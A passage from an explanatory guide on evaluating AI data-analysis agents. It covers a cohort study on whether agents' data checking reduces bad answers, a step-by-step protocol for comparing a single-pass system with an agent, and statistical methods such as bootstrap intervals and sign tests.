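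Agents that had checked more on earlier tasks were less likely to give a bad answer on the next one. One standard deviation more checking, roughly the typical distance of an agent from the average, was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a bad answer. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so if one agent had a 30% chance of a bad answer (odds of about 0.43), an agent that had checked one standard deviation more would have odds of about 0.35, or a 26% chance. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.67 to 0.98, so the true difference could be very small.

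If checking caused the whole difference, and every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, there would have been about 7% fewer bad answers (about 44 of the 631, with an interval from 0% to 14%).

However, the study doesn't prove that checking was the cause. Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model and the task, but agents with the same model could still differ in ways that affect both checking and accuracy. For instance, each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next. An agent that wrote good notes early on might both inspect its data more often and answer more accurately, even if the inspections didn't help.

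The trend over time doesn't show whether checking reduces bad answers either. Agents checked on 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten, while bad answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. But all agents did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have been easier. Bad answers include both wrong and missing ones, so even if checking does reduce them, it could be preventing crashes, silent errors or both.

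A stronger test would assign some agents to check more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on software repair by changing the instructions about writing tests. When the agent changed its behaviour as intended, the outcome stayed the same in 84% of cases. This is a reason to expect modest gains, but it doesn't contradict the cohort study, because writing tests is different from inspecting data before an analysis.

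The number of checks is also a crude measure. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, evaluates whether the tests they write catch deliberately broken code. Better models wrote fewer but more precise tests.

### Comparing a single pass with an agent

A team that has to choose between the two can run the comparison on its own work.

1. Collect real tasks and work out the right answers independently, with a tolerance for each number. Include some tasks that the data cannot answer.
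2. Write a complete output contract, give it to both systems, and try the grading software on a few answers that are known to be right. One unstated key name was enough to change the conclusion of Necula's first comparison.
3. Use the same model, data and background information for both. Add a third condition with the same number of blind retries, to separate the value of feedback from the value of trying again.
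4. Decide before the first run how harmful a wrong answer is and what result would justify using the agent. Dip and colleagues wrote down 39 predictions for their planned experiments, and 13 turned out wrong.
5. Run every task at least three times in each condition and count all the runs, not only the best one.
6. Grade each run as right, wrong, an abstention or a non-delivery, without knowing which system produced it. Rerun the submitted programs from scratch and compare any claims about the work with the logs.
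7. Record the cost of both systems, including the hours that people spend on writing checks and documentation.

The team should then compare the outcomes task by task. In this invented example, each system attempts 100 tasks once, and neither abstains:

| Single pass | Agent right | Agent wrong | Agent delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (40) | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong (20) | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Delivered nothing (40) | 18 | 16 | 6 |

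The agent completed 93 tasks, while the single pass completed 60. Of the 34 tasks that only the agent completed, it got 18 (53%) right. On the tasks that both completed, the agent corrected four wrong answers but got three wrong that the single pass had right, so it was about as accurate as the single pass. Overall, the agent gave 19 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than 19/14, or about 1.4, times as much harm as a right one does good.

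Three runs of the same task are not independent, so an estimate of the uncertainty has to treat each task as one unit. One method is the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each task it draws. It then recalculates the difference between the systems, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form the 95% confidence interval.

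With only a few tasks, a sign test is simpler. It counts the tasks on which each system did better and ignores ties. If the systems differ on six tasks and the agent does better on all of them, the probability of such a one-sided split by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five tasks it is about 6%, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold if the systems differ on fewer than six.

Finally, the team should read a sample of the agent's wrong answers and sort them by cause, because different causes need different remedies. Documentation should help an agent that uses the wrong function. An agent that selects the wrong rows needs a description of the data or a short contract that the user can read. If the data source ignores parts of a request, the harness should reject the request or withhold the result. The team should then test the remedy on new tasks, since it may fit the old ones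 too closely.
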